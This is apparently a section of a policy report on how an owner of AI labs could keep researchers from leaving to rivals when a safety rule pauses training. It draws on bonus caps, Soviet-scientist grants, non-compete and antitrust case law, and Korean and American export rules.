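The European Union capped bonuses for bank executives in 2013 at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018) followed the executives of 45 large banks in 14 countries from 2010 to 2016. It compared executives whose contracts had allowed bonuses above the cap with those whose contracts already complied, before and after the change.

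Talented executives did not generally leave. Turnover rose mainly among chief executives of badly performing banks, which looks more like dismissal than voluntary departure. Most of the others stayed because the banks raised fixed pay enough to make up for smaller bonuses. The bonus cap was meant to reduce risk-taking, but Colonnello and colleagues found no reduction, and several measures of risk went up. They treat the results as suggestive because executives with large bonuses already differed from the others. They also studied only top executives, and star researchers are probably more like star traders.

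A lab could make the same mistake with computing power. Suppose a rule stops a large pretraining run, and managers keep the frustrated team by giving it the idle chips for other capability research. Fewer people would leave, but the lab would do much of the work the rule was supposed to slow.

### Paying people to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The United States and others paid for civilian research to keep them at home. Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether this funding worked. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, according to the abstract of a 2005 conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western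 grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no difference.

The survey measured whether people said they would consider emigrating, not whether they did. Scientists who won Western grants may also have already been less inclined to leave. Little is known about actual moves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* quotes a Pentagon adviser's figure of about 300 emigrants from the Soviet biological weapons programme, but nobody knew how many of them had gone to countries of concern.

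Some of the money also went to people it was not meant for. Digges (2008) describes an audit of an American programme begun in 1994. The audit found that many recipients were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. In some cases the funds helped Russia and Ukraine train new scientists. An owner that offered research grants to everyone affected by a safety rule would have the same problem, because the people most willing to take the money might never have planned to leave.

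The grants are still the nearest precedent for Anthropic's current attempt to move capability researchers to safety work rather than leave them idle. Foreign grants probably brought Russian scientists contacts and standing as well as income. If that is why Western grants worked better, a reassigned pretraining researcher may care less about a bonus than about whether the new project is respected.

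Garden leave costs less than a general pay rise because only leavers get it. If ten senior researchers earning £500,000 each left a London lab every year, six months of leave for all of them would cost £2.5 million a year. In California, where non-competes are void, the fund could offer only a voluntary version. A California appeals court held in *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020) that an employer may forbid staff to compete with it while they work for it. A lab could therefore offer researchers a paid sabbatical for the length of a training pause and bar them from working for a rival during it. They could resign at any time, so the sabbatical would keep only people who were undecided about leaving.

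### Limiting who sees the most sensitive work

An employer can limit who knows a secret by deciding who works on what. This needs no new law and places no restrictions on people after they leave. It slows the secret's spread, but makes each departure from the small group that knows it more harmful.

The main drawback of limiting what each researcher knows is slower research. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer won permission for a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff discussed the whole project, because people solved problems faster when they understood how the parts fitted together. But Klaus Fuchs, a member of that staff, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

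If an AI lab limits knowledge of its methods to a small group, safety researchers are likely to be among those shut out. But someone who studies whether a new architecture hides a model's reasoning has to know the architecture. An owner that wants both secrecy and scrutiny would have to include safety staff in the group and accept that they may leave too.

### Buying out the founders

A fund that buys a small lab outright can use the sale-of-business exception to California's ban on non-competes. Under section 16601 of the Business and Professions Code, the seller must dispose of "all of his or her ownership interest". The promise not to compete covers only the area where the business has operated and lasts only while the buyer carries on a similar business there.

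The sale-of-business exception to California's ban on non-competes doesn't cover ordinary researchers. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a hair-transplant clinic had made a surgeon buy 9% of its shares and agree to sell them back when he left, and it used that sale to justify a non-compete. The court called the arrangement a sham. A genuine sale by a small shareholder can qualify. In *Vacco Industries v. Van Den Berg* (1992), the exception applied to a senior officer who sold his 3% stake as part of a sale of the whole company. A lab that gave all its staff shares and bought them back when they left would look much more like the clinic.

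Timing also limits non-competes signed when a company is sold. In *Fillpoint v. Maas* (2012), a seller had signed one non-compete that ran from the sale and another, in his employment contract, that ran from the day he left. The court refused to enforce the second. A founder who sells a lab in 2027 with a three-year non-compete is free to compete from 2030, even if they leave over a safety rule adopted in 2031.

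The requirement to sell everything conflicts with the most common way of keeping founders, which is to leave them with a large stake. A fund could probably buy all of a founder's shares and pay partly in shares of a parent company. This is affordable for a lab with 20 staff, but buying out a founder who held a hypothetical 2% of Anthropic at its listing value of $1.5 trillion would cost $30 billion.

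### Taking stakes in spinouts

If the fund can't stop people from founding a rival, it can invest in the rival. Alphabet already invests in rivals founded by former employees, though apparently not for safety reasons. The fund could make its money or chips conditional on terms such as outside evaluation before any training run above a certain size. Because the founders would have agreed to these terms, California's ban on non-competes would not apply, and the terms would bind the new company even after its founders left.

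Founders can refuse the terms, though, and Mirendil's quick fundraising suggests that other investors are easy to find. The terms would mostly attract founders who already agreed with them. Access to scarce chips gives an owner more bargaining power than cash does.

Investing in spinouts also makes them easier to start, so if a fund is known for backing people who leave the developers it owns, more people would leave. The fund would do better to offer money case by case, after someone resigns, than to announce a programme.

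### Why labs can't agree not to hire from each other

The most direct solution would be for the labs to promise not to recruit each other's researchers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) describes five secret agreements of this kind among Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. The companies agreed not to "cold call" employees, meaning to approach people who had not applied for a job. Apple and Google kept lists of companies whose employees their recruiters should not approach. When Apple complained of a breach, Google investigated and reported back. Adobe agreed to Apple's request because it expected retaliation if it refused.

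The department called these agreements "naked restraints of trade", which are illegal whether or not they do harm or have a good purpose, so a safety justification would not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition.

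The law is more lenient toward restrictions that are a necessary part of a legitimate deal. The settlement with the six companies allowed no-recruiting terms that were reasonably necessary for a merger, an investment or a joint project. For joint projects, the written terms had to identify the employees, cover only those directly involved and have an end date. The fund could probably use a narrow clause like this while inspecting a spinout it planned to invest in, but it could not use one to cover a whole research staff. The department also noted that some of the companies shared board members, and said such general ties did not justify broad restraints.

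Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, estimated that those no-poach agreements cut salaries by 5.6%. He compared salaries on the job site Glassdoor before and after the government's investigation, at the colluding companies and at others. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435 million in damages, or 14% of that $3.1 billion. Since 2016 the Justice Department has also treated such agreements as possible crimes, although a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita in 2022.

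Common ownership affects whether developers can legally agree not to hire each other's staff only if it amounts to control. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other, and lower courts have extended this to sister companies. A minority stake doesn't give this protection and may be part of the offence, as it was in the European Commission's case against the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo. Delivery Hero bought 16% of Glovo in 2018, and the shareholders' agreement contained clauses against hiring from each other, according to the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission Hits Fair Competition Milestone with Enforcements Against Delivery Companies* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025) reports that the illegal conduct ended only when Delivery Hero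 took sole control in 2022.

The European Commission fined Delivery Hero €223.3 million and Glovo €105.7 million. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, blamed "an anticompetitive use of Delivery Hero's minority stake" (Fortune, 2025). According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*, the two companies had also shared sensitive information and divided up national markets, so the hiring clauses alone might have led to smaller fines.

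| Who agrees not to hire | Antitrust position | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs that the fund wholly owns | Generally lawful | Almost none, because the same safety rule binds both |
| Two labs in which the fund has small stakes | Illegal, and the fund may be liable too | Little, unless their rules differ |
| A lab the fund owns and an outside rival | Illegal | Large, because these are the moves that matter |

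The version the fund can lawfully use therefore has the least effect. It might still annoy researchers enough that they go to an outside lab instead of the sister lab, which would add to leakage.

### How governments restrict people with strategic skills

Governments can restrict departures in ways private owners can't. South Korea's 2022 law on strategic industries, which first covered chips, displays and batteries, lets companies sign contracts that bar designated specialists from joining foreign competitors for a set time. A company that fears a leak can ask the government for records of when those people left and entered the country. Anyone who takes a designated technology abroad for use there faces at least five years in prison.

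Korean courts also enforce ordinary non-competes, though slowly. In February 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix memory designer to stop working for the American company Micron or pay 10 million won a day. The order came 19 months after the designer left in July 2022, when the two-year restriction had less than five months remaining. After a delay that long, knowledge of a frontier lab's architecture would have been out of date.

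The United States has restricted a specific activity rather than employment itself. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States would need a licence to help make advanced chips at plants in China. Within days the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there, and the Chinese memory maker Yangtze Memory asked American employees to leave. The first version of the rule also covered Americans working for companies in allied countries, many of whom the department exempted a year later. The rule took effect far faster than a court could have acted, but it gave some people a reason to change citizenship. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had given up his American citizenship.

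Both systems are aimed at moves abroad, so Korea's law doesn't stop a move from Samsung to SK hynix, nor does the American rule stop one from Anthropic to Meta. For a fund worried about domestic rivals, they are useful mainly as a model for a new law. That law could require researchers to get a licence before working on training runs above a certain size at any lab that had not accepted a given safety condition. Unlike a non-compete, it would leave them free to join that lab for other work. But a government willing to pass such a law could more simply regulate the training runs.

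### Objections to holding researchers

The first objection is that researchers did not choose the rule. Someone who joined a lab to train large models and then sees the training run postponed has a fair claim to do that work elsewhere. Gibson's estimate shows that limits on recruiting cost people money even when they never planned to move. Frontier researchers can bear a 5.6% loss more easily than most, but if a fund lobbied for wider non-competes, those would also bind laboratory technicians and junior engineers. Supporters can answer that a capability that endangers the public is not an ordinary product, and that people in other dangerous fields accept limits on how they use their skills. That answer justifies limits on the dangerous work better than limits on changing jobs.

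Retention schemes also raise the financial cost of leaving to warn the public. A larger grant of Anthropic shares would have made it harder for Jacob Coxon to leave. Secrecy rules reduce the number of people who could notice a problem, and legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't replace lost shares. The fund could let shares keep vesting for anyone who leaves for a regulator, a university or an outside evaluator. In California, a lawyer would have to check whether this amounts to a penalty on people who leave to compete.

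People who want safety staff to move freely have the most practical complaint, because a general restriction would also apply to researchers like Jan Leike. Exempting safety work would be complicated, since some safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also improve products, and a new employer could reassign a safety hire after a month. In London the fund could instead waive garden leave case by case, but the lab losing the researcher would then decide who counts as a safety researcher.

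### Asking for one rule that binds every developer

A rule that covers every lab avoids these objections, because it doesn't hold anyone in a job and no one could avoid the delay by changing labs. Competitors can also lobby for such a rule together without breaking American antitrust law, even if the rule would limit competition among them, under a doctrine that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The fund's labs and their rivals could therefore campaign together for a compulsory delay that they could not safely agree on in private.

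Congress has to pass the law, which takes time, and until it does the fund's rule applies only to its own labs. The fund could wait to adopt its delay until a law binds the other labs. No one would leave over the delay in the meantime, but it would not slow anything either.

The other difficulty is deciding which companies a law should cover. A law that exempted companies with little revenue, as parts of California's SB 53 do, would make the neolabs the obvious place for departing researchers to go, since they have less compute but billions of dollars to hire with. A threshold based on the size of a training run would cover a neolab once its runs were large enough to matter, but it would miss methods that improve a model after pretraining.

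Researchers could still leave the country, but emigrating is a bigger step than moving to another state, and the evidence is mixed on whether inventors move even between states to escape a law. Under an American law, the 30 people who would have joined unconstrained labs across town would have to decide whether one training run was worth emigrating for.
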